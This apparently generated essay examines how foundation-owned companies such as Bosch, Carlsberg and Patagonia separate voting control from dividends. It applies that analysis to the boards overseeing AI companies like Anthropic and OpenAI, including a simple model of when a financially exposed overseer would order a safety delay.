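# Separating voting control from economic ownership in foundation-owned companies

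## Votes, dividends and ownership by foundations

A foundation-owned company is a business controlled by a foundation, a legal body with no owners or members. Examples include the brewer Carlsberg, the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the watchmaker Rolex and the engineering group Robert Bosch. Usually the foundation that votes the shares also collects the dividends and gives part of them away. In a few companies, one body holds most of the votes and another receives most of the dividends. At Bosch, a charity holds 94% of the capital while a separate industrial trust holds 93% of the votes. In this arrangement, called a split, the control body is the entity with the deciding votes, and the charitable holder is the entity that receives and spends the dividends.

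### The share as a bundle of rights

Voting rights give shareholders the power to elect directors and decide other matters put to them. Economic rights give them a claim on dividends and on the proceeds of a sale or liquidation. An ordinary share carries both in fixed proportion, so an investor with 30% of the shares has 30% of the votes and receives 30% of every dividend. This is usually called one share, one vote.

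Votes are usually proportional to economic ownership, but they don't have to be. For example, a company has ten shares and pays out €100 a year. Anna owns one share and a charity owns nine. Under one share, one vote, Anna gets €10 and loses every vote on which the charity disagrees with her. If the charity's shares carry no votes, Anna still gets €10 and the charity €90, but Anna alone elects the board. In a milder version, each of the charity's shares has one vote and Anna's has ten. She then has 10 of the 19 votes, about 53%, which is still enough to win. In the most extreme version, Anna's share has all the votes but no right to dividends, so she controls the company but earns nothing from it as a shareholder.

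Some countries cap non-voting shares at a quarter of a company's capital. The OECD shows how a company can respect this cap and still separate votes from dividends. The company issues 100 voting shares and 33 non-voting ones, and pays 27 times the ordinary dividend on each non-voting share. The voting shareholders then hold all the votes but receive only about 10% of the dividends. The number of shares in each class is therefore a poor guide to who receives the dividends, which also depends on the terms of the shares.

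Rules on unequal voting rights have alternated between permissive and strict. The French commercial code of 1807 already allowed exceptions to one share, one vote, whereas the New York Stock Exchange excluded companies with two classes of shares from 1940 to 1986. Recently, rules have become more permissive. In the OECD's survey of about 50 jurisdictions, at least 90% let companies issue shares with almost no voting rights, and 60% allowed different numbers of votes per share in 2024, up from 44% in 2020. The typical user of these structures is a technology founder who wants to sell stock to the public and keep control. Such a founder normally also keeps a large fortune in the company. The body that controls a foundation-owned company may have almost no economic stake in it, which makes the separation of control from ownership much more radical.

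### Companies that belong to a foundation

The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a draft statute for national legislators, defines a foundation as a legal person with no owners, members or shareholders. Its assets are irrevocably separate from its founder's, and its governing board acts in the interest of the purposes the founder chose. An enterprise foundation, which many writers call an "industrial foundation", is a foundation with a controlling interest in a business. Control normally means a majority of the votes, though 30% or less can be enough where the other shareholders are many and small. Charitable foundations that companies set up to give away some of their profits are not enterprise foundations, because the company controls the foundation. Britain and Ireland have no foundations in the continental sense, but use charitable trusts or companies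 limited by guarantee for similar purposes.

A foundation has no owners, so nobody can sell it, inherit it or vote out its board. According to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018), the founder of a Danish foundation usually picks the first board, and the board then picks its own successors. The Carlsberg Foundation is an exception, because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its entire board. Directors receive a fixed fee, somewhat below what comparable investor-owned companies pay, and no stock options. State officials check whether the board has followed the law and the charter, but do not intervene in business decisions.

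The most common reason for transferring a company to a foundation is succession. A founder near the end of working life can leave the shares to heirs, sell them to investors or transfer them to a foundation. Heirs may have no interest in the business or may quarrel over it, and each generation divides the shares further. A foundation does not die or have children, so it can keep the shares together. In *Family firms and family foundations*, an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute, the law professor Anne Sanders uses the phrase "immortal successor" for such a foundation.

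A foundation's majority also protects the company from takeover, because a bidder cannot buy shares that the foundation refuses to sell. Many charters oblige the foundation to keep its majority. Steen Thomsen (2012), in *What Do We Know (and Not Know) about Industrial Foundations?*, explains the logic with a founder who wants above all that the company should survive. If the founder burned the share certificates, value and control would pass to the remaining shareholders, or go to managers and employees as higher pay. The founder can prevent this by giving the shares to a foundation, which may earn profits but may not distribute them to the people who run it.

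Charters often rank charity as the foundation's second purpose. The charter of the foundation behind Hempel, a Danish paint maker, puts the continuation and development of the company first. The foundation supports cultural, scientific or humanitarian causes out of its profits only to the extent that the board has achieved that first purpose. Other foundations put charity first, and some exist to support the founder's family.

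Taxes also seem to explain much of the difference between countries in how common enterprise foundations are. Thomsen (2026), in *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?*, a Danish survey of the research written for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary, observes that these foundations are more common in countries such as Denmark and Sweden, where taxes on private wealth used to be very high. Those taxes gave owners a good reason to transfer their companies to foundations. Denmark has since cut them, and far fewer owners now do this. Tax cannot be the whole explanation, since many of the large Danish foundations are older than the wealth taxes. American law discourages foundation ownership. Under rules that date from 1969, a private foundation that keeps more than 20% of a business can face a tax of up to 200% on the excess. Some American cases survive under exceptions,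 including the school trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey.

Foundation ownership is very rare worldwide, mostly because it requires founders to give up most of their fortune. Thomsen's very rough guess is that there are 2,500 enterprise foundations with 4,300 independent companies, or 0.002% of all companies.

Foundation ownership is unusually common in Northern Europe, especially Denmark. In *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, Schroeder and Thomsen found that listed companies in which a foundation has at least 20% of the votes made up 63% of stock market value in Denmark, 18.9% in Sweden, 7.9% in Norway and 3.0% in Finland. The German figure was only 3.8%, but it leaves out unlisted groups such as Bosch. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022), in *Enterprise Foundations*, give 40% for Denmark in one passage and about half in another, so the Danish share is best described as "roughly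 half". A handful of very large companies dominate these shares of market value. Foundation-owned companies provide just over 6% of Danish jobs, and about 100 large foundations account for more than 95% of the whole group's economic activity.

### Legal tools for a split

A founder who wants the votes in one place and the dividends in another can choose among several devices, and lawyers often combine them.

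Non-voting shares are the simplest way to separate votes from dividends. The company issues two classes of shares, one with votes and one without, or one with many votes and one with few. Danish foundations mostly use this to raise money, with the foundation keeping the high-vote shares and the public buying the others. A charity can also hold the low-vote shares. The European Law Institute describes groups of related foundations in which one exercises control while others hold low-vote shares and mainly give money away. Non-voting shares are rarely without any voting rights, however. Their holders often have to approve, as a class, any change that damages their rights, and in some companies they gain votes if the company fails to pay their dividend.

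A narrower instrument is a special class of share that carries mainly or only the right to appoint some or all of the directors, usually with the right to remove them as well. The share need not carry a dividend, and the ordinary shares can keep their votes on other matters, such as a merger. Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, a 2026 law review article, treat the power to appoint the board as a form of control in its own right, alongside a majority of the votes. The holder's control is indirect, however, because the directors it chooses run the company under their own legal duties.

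A founder can also transfer the votes to a separate body, such as a partnership or trust, whose members decide how to vote. This body receives either the voting rights alone or a small block of shares that carries them. The industrial trust at Bosch is a partnership. In Germany and Switzerland the second body is often another foundation, which gives a "double foundation". In the United States it may be a purpose trust, which exists to achieve a stated purpose, such as keeping a company independent, rather than to benefit named people. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could take a neglectful trustee to court, its drafters usually name somebody to enforce it. Since 2008 Delaware law has allowed such trusts to last forever, even when the purpose is not charitable.

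At the clothing company Patagonia, a purpose trust holds 100% of the voting stock and a nonprofit holds 98% of the economic interest, according to the European Law Institute's *ALI and ELI Host Joint Webinar on Enterprise Foundations*. Eldar and Ørberg attribute this split to tax treatment. Because the nonprofit does not manage the company, its income from the company counts as passive and is exempt from income tax. The European Law Institute likewise reports that founders usually set up double foundations for tax purposes. A split is therefore weak evidence that the founder worried about how a financial stake would affect a controller's judgement.

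Depositary receipts separate votes from dividends without changing the company's own shares. A foundation known as a trust office, common in the Netherlands and Belgium, takes over the shares and issues a receipt for each one. It votes the shares and passes the dividends to the receipt holders. Families use this arrangement to keep the votes with competent people while relatives receive the income, and managers have used it to make themselves harder to remove.

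A public benefit corporation is an American for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The form changes what directors must weigh, but not who elects them or who collects the dividends, so it does not separate voting control from economic ownership. For example, OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have made the business a public benefit corporation and ended the nonprofit's control. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) criticised that plan. In the version that took effect, the business is also a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit kept the power to name and remove its directors, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

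### An overseer that lives off the company

Some AI companies have given a nonprofit or a trust power over their boards so that it can put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. Suppose this overseer is a charity that owns a quarter of a company worth $400 billion and depends on that stake to fund its grants. The company's researchers find a worrying fault in a new model and recommend a six-month delay. If the delay lowers the company's value by a tenth, the charity loses $10 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other causes. Its directors may still order the delay, but they have a reason to hesitate that a body without shares would not have. Valuation dependence is the degree to which an overseer's money, budget or position rises and falls with the company's market value. The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and owns about 26% of its equity,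 has considerable valuation dependence. Eldar and Ørberg want the board of a controlling nonprofit to be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the business. They are thinking chiefly of outside investors, and their rule does not cover cases where the nonprofit itself is the large shareholder.

There are three main positions on whether separating votes from dividends would help. The first is that whoever controls the company should have no money at stake in it. The second is that the same owner should have both the votes and the dividends. The third is that a split mainly protects insiders, whatever its founders intended.

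## The case for a controller with no money at stake

Bosch's charity, the steward ownership movement and the AI company Anthropic all have reasons for giving voting control to people who do not receive the profits. Only Anthropic's reasons concern an overseer that may have to act against the company's commercial interest.

### Charity and business at Bosch

The Robert Bosch Stiftung, the charity at Bosch, transferred the votes attached to its shares to the industrial trust. The charity's paper, *The Bosch Constitution*, presents this as a way to keep philanthropy and business apart. It quotes Hans L. Merkle, who was running the company in 1972 and wanted the charity to serve the common good "without thereby questioning the company's own business practices as such".

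A charity might fund research into air pollution while the company sells parts for diesel engines. If the charity also had the votes, people would ask why it did not use them to stop the sales, and the company's managers would watch its grants for hints of a change in strategy. Without the votes, the charity can fund the research and leave the product range to others. The separation also protects the business, because a charity that is short of money for its projects cannot vote itself a higher dividend or sell off a division. Bosch says the charity has no influence over the group's strategy.

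This only partly supports a split at an AI company, because Merkle wanted a charity that would leave the business alone, whereas an AI company's overseer is supposed to question the company.

### Steward ownership

The Purpose Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to ordinary shareholder ownership, coined the term "steward-ownership". According to its *UK Stories of Purpose*, it did so after finding that many companies with unusual ownership structures shared two principles. Cools and Bueken (2025), in *Steward Ownership Hybrid Structures Beyond Noble Purposes*, also trace both principles to the foundation and note that the literature cites them widely.

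Under the first principle, self-determination, people closely connected to the company's work and mission control it, and they cannot trade that control. The Purpose Foundation's *Steward-ownership* calls these people "stewards, not absentee owners". Under the second principle, purpose-orientation, profits are a means to the company's purpose. The company can reinvest or donate them, or use them to cover the cost of capital, but shareholders cannot extract the value the company creates.

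A steward who can neither sell the shares nor keep the profits gains nothing from a generous takeover bid, or from cutting research to pay a bigger dividend. At Bosch, the voting shares pass from one generation of stewards to the next without being sold or inherited. The Purpose Foundation credits this structure with the company's lasting "entrepreneurial freedom".

The Purpose Foundation's standard example of steward ownership is the double foundation, which "legally separates money and power". It lists Bosch, Patagonia and the German retailer Globus as examples. The search engine Ecosia uses another form, the veto share. Its stewards hold 99% of the votes and no economic rights, while an independent nonprofit holds the other 1% and can veto any change that would undo the arrangement. But the Purpose Foundation also counts Carlsberg and the optics company Zeiss as steward-owned, and in each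 of these a single foundation has both the votes and the dividends. A director of the Carlsberg Foundation cannot personally keep the dividends, but a bad year for the brewery still means less money for grants. Steward ownership therefore rules out personal profit for the people in control but allows the institution they run to depend financially on the company. This is less strict than the case for a controller with no money at stake, and it gives no reason to object to the OpenAI Foundation's stake as such.

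The doctrine also favours insiders. Their closeness to an engineering company means that they understand it, but the same closeness could be a weakness in an AI company's safety overseer, because insiders usually have salaries and reputations, and often shares, that depend on the company's growth.

### Anthropic's disinterested trustees

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with the power to elect directors, to represent interests that ordinary stockholders do not. Anthropic argues that directors of a normal company have incentives to favour the stockholders' financial interests, because stockholders can elect, remove and sue them, and because companies often pay them in shares.

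That is acceptable as long as the other people affected can protect their own interests. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for better terms or go elsewhere, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge for the risks it bears. Economists call uncompensated effects like these, such as factory pollution, externalities. Anthropic believes that AI may produce larger externalities than any earlier technology, including threats to national security and to humanity as a whole, and that laws and social norms have not caught up.

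The public benefit corporation solves part of the problem. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. Even directors who thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform would have breached their duties by refusing such a high price. In a public benefit corporation, they could have considered more than the price. But directors who are allowed to consider the public may not do so, especially when the people who can dismiss them want the money. Anthropic therefore gave some of the power to dismiss directors to what it calls "a different kind of stockholder".

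Anthropic wants the trustees for extreme events and does not expect them to intervene in everyday business, where it thinks public benefit and profit mostly coincide. For instance, the trustees might make sure executives who would rather be first to market have a reason to test a new model for catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The special share through which they vote has no economic rights. When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined the trust in 2026, Anthropic said that trustees own no equity, do not share in profits and are paid only for their time and service.

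The argument from externalities explains why stockholders' interests are a poor guide to dangerous decisions, but not why people without a stake would do better. A trustee who loses no money from a delay also has no financial reason to do the tedious work of finding out whether one is necessary. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2026) draw on behavioural economics and organisational science to argue that an organisation's purpose can motivate and discipline people where shareholders would otherwise have to control and monitor them. They use this to explain why nonprofit businesses thrive in fields from brewing to AI. However, many nonprofit owners receive dividends as well as holding votes, so these businesses' success is only indirect evidence for a controller with no stake at all.

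### A model of the overseer's decision

A simple model helps to show how much a stake can matter. An overseer is deciding whether to order a delay. B is the benefit of the delay to the public, in dollars, and L is the resulting loss in the company's value. The overseer owns a share s of the company, so its own loss is s·L. Finally, k is the weight it puts on a dollar of its own money relative to a dollar of public benefit. The overseer orders the delay when

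B > k·s·L

Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and a delay would cost 8% of its value, so L is $40 billion. An overseer with 25% of the shares would lose $10 billion and, if k is 1, would order the delay only when the public benefit is more than $10 billion. An overseer with no shares would lose nothing, so its threshold would be zero whatever the value of k.

Now suppose the delay would give researchers time to fix a fault that could cause an accident with $1 trillion of damage. Cutting the probability of this accident by one percentage point is worth $10 billion. If the researchers expect the delay to cut it by half a point, B is $5 billion. The overseer with a quarter of the shares lets the release go ahead, and the one without shares delays it. As the company grows, the overseer with shares requires a larger benefit to accept a delay. At a valuation of $2 trillion, with the same 8%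 loss, the overseer with 25% would delay only if doing so cut the probability by more than four points, although the accident would be equally harmful.

A charity can have a high k without being greedy. One that gives all its money away might set k at 1 because it thinks a dollar of grants does a dollar's worth of good. If it thinks its medical grants do three dollars' worth, k is 3 and the threshold rises to $30 billion. The more good a charity thinks its grants do, the more reluctant it should be to order a delay.

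A defender of the stake could say that this is right, because lost medical research is a real loss to the public. That would be a good reply if the overseer could measure B, but nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented accident to within half a percentage point. The researchers' honest estimates might run from 0.1% to 3%, and an overseer with $10 billion at stake has a reason to find the low ones convincing. A split gives the judgement to somebody without that reason. This seems the best argument for a split, and it applies even if everyone involved is honest and generous.

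Under the formula, an overseer with no stake would order a $40 billion delay for one dollar of public benefit, which is why critics say that such a controller lacks discipline. Anthropic relies on a legal duty to prevent this. Its trustees must ensure that the company balances stockholders' financial interests with the public's interests, so they have to take L into account even though none of the money is theirs.

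### Seven channels of valuation dependence

The model covers only money that belongs to the overseer. In practice, a company's market value can affect an overseer in at least seven ways, and separating voting control from economic ownership removes only the first two.

1. The stake. This is the loss s·L in the model, to which the OpenAI Foundation is exposed. A split gives the shares to another body and so sets s to zero.

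2. The grant budget. A charity has programmes, employees and grantees that need money every year. This can make it dependent on a company even if it owns no shares, for example because the company has promised it 2% of profits. In a split, the charitable holder has the grant budget and the control body has none. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund for donations, which is separate from the trust, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The separation is only as good as the division of people, because somebody who sits on both bodies brings the charity's worries along.

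3. Pay and staff. The control body needs fees for its members, and probably lawyers and technical experts. If the company provides them, the overseer depends on it even without owning shares. Anthropic's trustees can request company information and resources, according to the trust's own lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company can refuse in some cases, such as when the expense is clearly unreasonable. A fixed fee does not rise with the share price, but members may also hope for a job. In August 2026 one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. This need not have influenced any decision Cuéllar made as a trustee. Still, a seat on the trust can evidently lead to an executive post at the company.

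4. Appointment and reappointment. People who want to keep their seats have a reason to please whoever fills them. Anthropic chose the first trustees. The trustees now choose their own successors, but they must consult the company's directors and chief executive, and each term lasts only one year. Morley and colleagues defend the short terms as a way to make trustees face frequent review by their peers. Short terms also give a trustee who annoys everyone less time to do so.

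5. Shares owned by the directors it appoints. A control body usually acts through a board. If a director owns $20 million of stock, an 8% fall costs that director $1.6 million. This is tiny next to the public benefit at issue, but most people put a far higher weight on their own savings than on a stranger's. Overlapping boards make the problem worse. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the tax scholar Ellen Aprill finds it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

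6. The company's need for outside capital. An overseer that cares only about safety may still fear a fall in value if the company then can't raise the money it needs. Anthropic says that its safety research depends on building the most advanced models, which commercial success helps to pay for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand, and expects it to need more. Suppliers of capital can also press an overseer directly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back within four days, and most of the directors responsible left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to safety concerns, but a board acting on safety grounds could face the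 same pressure.

7. Powers to override it. The control body may own nothing and still lose its powers to people who own a lot. A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The founders have 50.1% of the general votes, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' votes come from a special share without economic rights, just like the trustees' share. But the founders also own ordinary stock, so having a voting share that pays nothing does not make them financially disinterested.

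Careful drafting can reduce several of the financial influences that remain after control is split from ownership. A founder could give the control body its own endowment, invested outside the company, and could lengthen its members' terms or forbid the directors it appoints from owning shares. Override powers are harder to give up. Anthropic kept the stockholders' power to change the trust because it regards the arrangement as an experiment and wants a way to correct mistakes. The need for capital is the hardest to address, because no charter can make investors fund a company that they expect the control body to hold back.

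## How Bosch separates votes from dividends

Bosch makes car parts, power tools, household appliances and heating systems. It employs about 413,000 people and had sales of €91 billion in 2025. It has kept votes and dividends separate since 1964, long enough to see how a control body with almost no money at stake behaves. The company isn't listed on a stock market, so its charity depends on the dividend and has no share price to monitor.

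### A founder who did not want a foundation

Robert Bosch opened a workshop for precision mechanics and electrical engineering in Stuttgart in 1886. In 1921 he set up a holding company, Vermögensverwaltung Bosch, and made seven men he trusted its shareholders. After he died in 1942, they also acted as his executors. Kögel and Berg (2011) report in *Die Unternehmensverfassung des Hauses Bosch als Grundmodell der Doppelstiftung* that the executors had 30 years to devise a company constitution that would serve both his business and his charitable aims. Berg was managing director of the charity when the paper appeared, so this is partly an insider's account.

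Robert Bosch wrote detailed guidelines for his seven executors in 1935 but let them choose the ownership structure. According to stewards.gr's case study *Bosch*, his will set out three possible structures, and the executors picked one.

Robert Bosch avoided creating a foundation because state authorities supervise foundations in Germany, and he did not want them overseeing his life's work. Although the company is the standard example of a double foundation, its structure therefore contains no foundation in the legal sense. The charity is a limited company with *Stiftung*, the German word for foundation, in its name, and the industrial trust is a limited partnership.

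The executors took about 20 of the 30 years they had. The holding company already owned 22.5% of Bosch, and between 1962 and 1964 it bought most of the rest from the heirs. The heirs accepted a moderate price and spent most of the money on setting up foundations of their own. The holding company also changed its articles to qualify as a charity, and in 1969 it took the name Robert Bosch Stiftung. After the purchases it owned about 86% of Bosch, but it gave up the votes on the shares it had bought. A new company, the forerunner of today's industrial trust, took control of the business.

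### The tax rule behind the split

German tax law explains much of this separation. A charity pays no tax on income from managing its assets, which can include dividends, but it does pay tax on income from running a business. In the early 1960s the tax authorities treated a charity with more than 25% of a company's votes as running a business. With 86% of the votes, the Bosch charity would have paid tax on every dividend, but it could receive the dividends tax-free by giving up votes.

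Kögel and Berg are not quite consistent about how much the tax rule mattered. In their history of the transfer, they call it decisive for the design. Later they deny that tax is the main motive for such splits, but they do so in reply to critics who regard double foundations as an abuse of tax law. That criticism would be much harder to answer if tax had been the main motive, so the denial deserves less weight than the history.

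The founder's wishes explain why the executors needed both a protected company and a well-funded charity, but not why the charity could not have the votes. A single body with both votes and dividends might have satisfied him, as it satisfied the founders of many Danish companies, if the 25% rule had not made it expensive. There is also no sign that anybody in 1964 feared dividends would distort the charity's judgement if it controlled the company. Merkle's argument for keeping philanthropy and business apart dates from 1972, eight years after the split.

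The tax rule has since softened. By 2011 a charity's stake in a limited company or stock corporation normally counted as asset management, however many votes it held, unless the charity had considerable influence on day-to-day management. A charity could therefore meet the rule by staying out of the business. Kögel and Berg think this would be dangerous because nobody could control the managers, and they recommend a second body to do so.

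Another reason given for the split concerns spending. German charities must in principle spend their income within about two years, whereas a manufacturer needs reserves for new factories and bad years. A body responsible for both would face conflicting demands whenever it decided how much profit to pay out. With the split, the control body can leave money in the company, and the charity only has to spend what it receives.

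### Capital and votes today

Bosch's *Corporate profile 2026* (2026) gives the current division, apart from the family's tiny remaining stake, which the charity announced in 2020.

| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung, the charity | about 94% | none |
| ERBO II, a nonprofit company founded by the family | about 5% | none |
| Robert Bosch GmbH, the company itself | about 1% | none |
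| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, the industrial trust | 0.01% | about 93% |
| Bosch family | 0.001% | about 7% |

Bosch's articles attach 93% of the votes to the trust's share, which has a face value of €120,000 in a company with about €1.2 billion of share capital. If this share earns dividends at the ordinary rate, the trust received about €29,000 of the €289 million that Bosch paid for 2025, or less than €3,000 for each of its ten partners. In the model of the overseer's decision, *s* is 0.0001.

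Until 2020, the family owned about 7.4% of the capital and had about 7% of the votes. It then gave away almost all of its capital in two parts (Robert Bosch Stiftung, *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH*, 2020). About 5.4 percentage points went to ERBO II. Another 2 points went to the Gänsheide-Stiftung, a small charitable fund that the main charity administers, which is why the charity's holding rose from 92% to 94%. The family kept 0.001% of the capital, with a face value of roughly €12,000, and this stake still carries about 7% of the votes.

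In effect, the family did what the executors had done in 1964, passing the dividends to charities and keeping the votes. With 7% of the votes, the family cannot block the trust, whose 93% is well above the three-quarters majority that German law normally requires to change a company's articles. But the votes give the founder's descendants a voice at the shareholders' meeting, and their spokesman, Christof Bosch, is also one of the trust's partners.

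The split also makes both stakes hard to sell. Kögel and Berg argue that hardly anyone would buy the charity's shares, which bring no influence, and that nobody would pay for the trust's influence without the prospect of a return. A bidder for Bosch would need to persuade both the charity and the trust to sell.

### How the industrial trust works

The trust has two general partners, who are personally liable for its debts, and eight limited partners, who in 2011 had each paid in €6,000. When a partner leaves, the partners choose a successor by majority vote. A partnership has no state supervisor comparable to a foundation's. This keeps officials away from the company, as the founder wanted, but it also means that no authority checks whether the partners do their job.

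Bosch's summary describes the trust's job as safeguarding the company's long-term existence, and in particular its financial independence. The summary does not mention the size of the dividend or any harm the company's products might do to the public. The trust's duty is therefore narrower than that of Anthropic's trustees, and a partner who cared only about the company's survival would fulfill it.

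The trust's main power is to choose the people who supervise the managers. Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. The law gives employees half the supervisory board seats in a company of Bosch's size, so ten of Bosch's twenty supervisors represent employees. These ten include works council leaders and officials of the metalworkers' union IG Metall. The shareholders elect the other ten, and the trust decides the result because it holds 93% of the votes.

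If the two sides tie, the chair can cast a second vote. The chair, Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, is also one of the trust's general partners. The ten members on the shareholders' side can therefore outvote the employees' side as long as they agree, and the trust can replace any who do not.

Six of the ten shareholder seats on the supervisory board currently belong to partners in the trust. The other four shareholder representatives include the economist Beatrice Weder di Mauro and Matthias Madelung, a member of the charity's board of trustees. Membership of the trust and the supervisory board can change separately. When the pollster Renate Köcher left both in 2025, Bosch announced Gerd Chrzanowski as her successor in the trust and Martina Merz as her successor on the supervisory board.

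Chrzanowski stayed for only a year. He also runs the Schwarz Group, a retailer whose business increasingly overlaps with Bosch's, and Bosch said both sides had agreed he would leave to avoid potential conflicts of interest. Alexander Birken, who chairs the supervisory board of the Otto Group, another retailer, replaced him in April 2026. The trust evidently takes some outside conflicts more seriously than those involving Bosch insiders, since its partners include Bosch's chief executive, his deputy and Asenkerschbaumer, a former deputy chief executive.

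Besides choosing supervisors, the trust could give Bosch's managers binding instructions. Bosch is a GmbH, a German limited company, and shareholders of a GmbH can normally do this, unlike those of a German stock corporation. It is not publicly known whether the trust has ever done so.

### Who sets the dividend

The managers propose how much of the year's profit to pay out, and the supervisory board reviews the proposal. The board endorsed the proposal for 2024, according to *Ambitions*, Bosch's annual report for that year. The shareholders of a GmbH then make the final decision, unless the articles of association give it to someone else. At every stage, the people with most of the power represent the trust or owe their positions to it, although the trust receives almost none of the money.

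The 2024 figures are easier to follow than those for 2025, when Bosch made a loss. In 2024 the group earned €1,332 million after tax and paid a total dividend of €186 million, so it kept about €1,146 million. The charity, Robert Bosch Stiftung, received €166.1 million of the dividend, according to its audited accounts (*Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht 31. Dezember 2025*). Out of every €100 of profit, €86 stayed in the company, €12.50 went to the charity and about €1.50 went to other shareholders.

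A dividend legally comes out of the parent company's own profit and reserves. The parent made a profit of €735 million in 2024, and Bosch paid out a quarter of it. By either measure, Bosch kept most of its profit in the business.

The charity receives about 89% of the dividend, although it holds 94% of the capital. The most likely explanation is a preference dividend that Bosch's articles granted to the family's shares in 2011 and that may have passed to ERBO II with those shares. The charity's percentage of the dividend has stayed the same for three years, while the total dividend has varied widely as a share of profit.

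| Financial year | Group result after tax | Total dividend | Dividend as a share of profit | Received by the charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €2,640 million | €170 million | 6% | €151.8 million |
| 2024 | €1,332 million | €186 million | 14% | €166.1 million |
| 2025 | loss of about €400 million | €289 million | no profit to share | €258.0 million |

Bosch's profit halved in 2024, but its dividend rose. In 2025 the group made a loss, and the dividend rose by another 55% (Bosch, 2026). Similarly, during the financial crisis in 2009, Bosch had an operating loss of more than €1.2 billion but used reserves to pay its dividend. The charity received €66.9 million, slightly more than the year before.

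The charity's needs may explain the latest dividend increase better than the company's results do. The charity owns a hospital in Stuttgart and plans to spend €166.4 million on its buildings in 2026, after setting aside €91.1 million for the hospital in 2025. It based its 2026 budget on a much higher dividend after what it calls close coordination with Bosch's management, and the actual payment came within €0.3 million of the plan. This doesn't prove that Bosch raised the dividend for the hospital, but the charity clearly knows roughly how much to expect and talks to the people who decide the amount.

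The charity depends on one company, but a bad year affects it less than that dependence would suggest. The company deliberately keeps its payment to the charity steady, and the charity records its shares at their original cost, about €5.1 billion, rather than at market value.

### What the charity gives up

Without votes, the charity cannot make Bosch pay a larger dividend. If Bosch had paid out a third of its 2024 profit, the total dividend would have been €444 million, and the charity's usual 89% share would have been about €396 million. That is €230 million more than it actually received, and the difference exceeds the €198 million it spent on its charitable work in 2025.

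Retained profits make the company more valuable, and the charity owns 94% of it, so on paper the charity gains from them. But it has no vote on when the company pays those profits out, and it would struggle to find a buyer for its non-voting shares. It benefits from reinvestment only if later managers and partners decide to raise dividends. So far they have, paying almost four times as much for 2025 as in 2009, before adjusting for inflation.

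The charity has few sources of income besides its Bosch dividend. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Transparency* names no other source that provides more than 10% of its annual income. In 2025 the dividend made up about three quarters of its income, and most of the rest came from a gain on its investment fund that was far larger than the previous year's. The charity also rents its offices from Bosch, and at the end of 2025 it had €38 million in a clearing account with the company and no money in the bank. This dependence would make it awkward for the charity to oppose the company even if it had votes.

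The charity also gives up any say over what Bosch makes. It funds projects on climate change, among other subjects. In April 2026 Bosch's chief executive, Stefan Hartung, argued that the European Union should leave more room for hybrids and efficient combustion engines, in a speech with the finance chief published as *Developing forward* (Hartung and Forschner, 2026). If the charity's experts thought this was bad for the climate, they could not replace the managers. The trust could do so through the supervisory board, but its mandate does not include protecting the climate.

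Although the charity has no legal influence over the company, Madelung and Christof Bosch sit on both the charity's board of trustees and the company's supervisory board. Christof Bosch is also a partner in the trust. The two can bring the charity's concerns to the supervisory board and the company's concerns to the charity, but they hold only two of the twenty supervisory seats and, as supervisors, owe their duty to the company.

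### Job cuts

In 2025 Bosch announced about 13,000 further job cuts to close an annual cost gap of €2.5 billion. By April 2026 it had reached agreements with employee representatives at all the affected German sites of its car parts business. Hartung and Forschner put restructuring costs for 2025 at €2.7 billion, which helps explain the loss. The workforce fell by about 5,100 that year, or by about 15,000 after adjusting for acquisitions and other changes in what Bosch counts.

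Hartung and Forschner did not mention any decision by the trust in their speech. The trust's known role was indirect, in that it had chosen half the supervisory board, and the board had discussed the cost-cutting plans at length in 2024. The trust may have pressed for the cuts, softened them or accepted them, but no public evidence shows which.

The job cuts fit the controller's mandate to secure the company's long-term existence, since it could reasonably conclude that a smaller Bosch is safer than one that loses money every year. A controller without an economic stake therefore doesn't guarantee gentle treatment for employees. Bosch may have found it easier to accept a loss in 2025 because no shareholder was waiting for a higher share price, but companies with ordinary investors also take large restructuring charges in a single year, so this is weak evidence in favor of separating votes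 from dividends.

Self-interest is an unlikely motive for the trust, even though the dividend rose while Bosch was cutting jobs. In an ordinary company, people would suspect the controlling shareholders of protecting their own income at the employees' expense. At Bosch, the trust's partners gained almost nothing from the higher dividend, and most of the money went to a charity with a hospital to rebuild. The increase of €103 million was also small compared with the restructuring costs.

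### The largest acquisition

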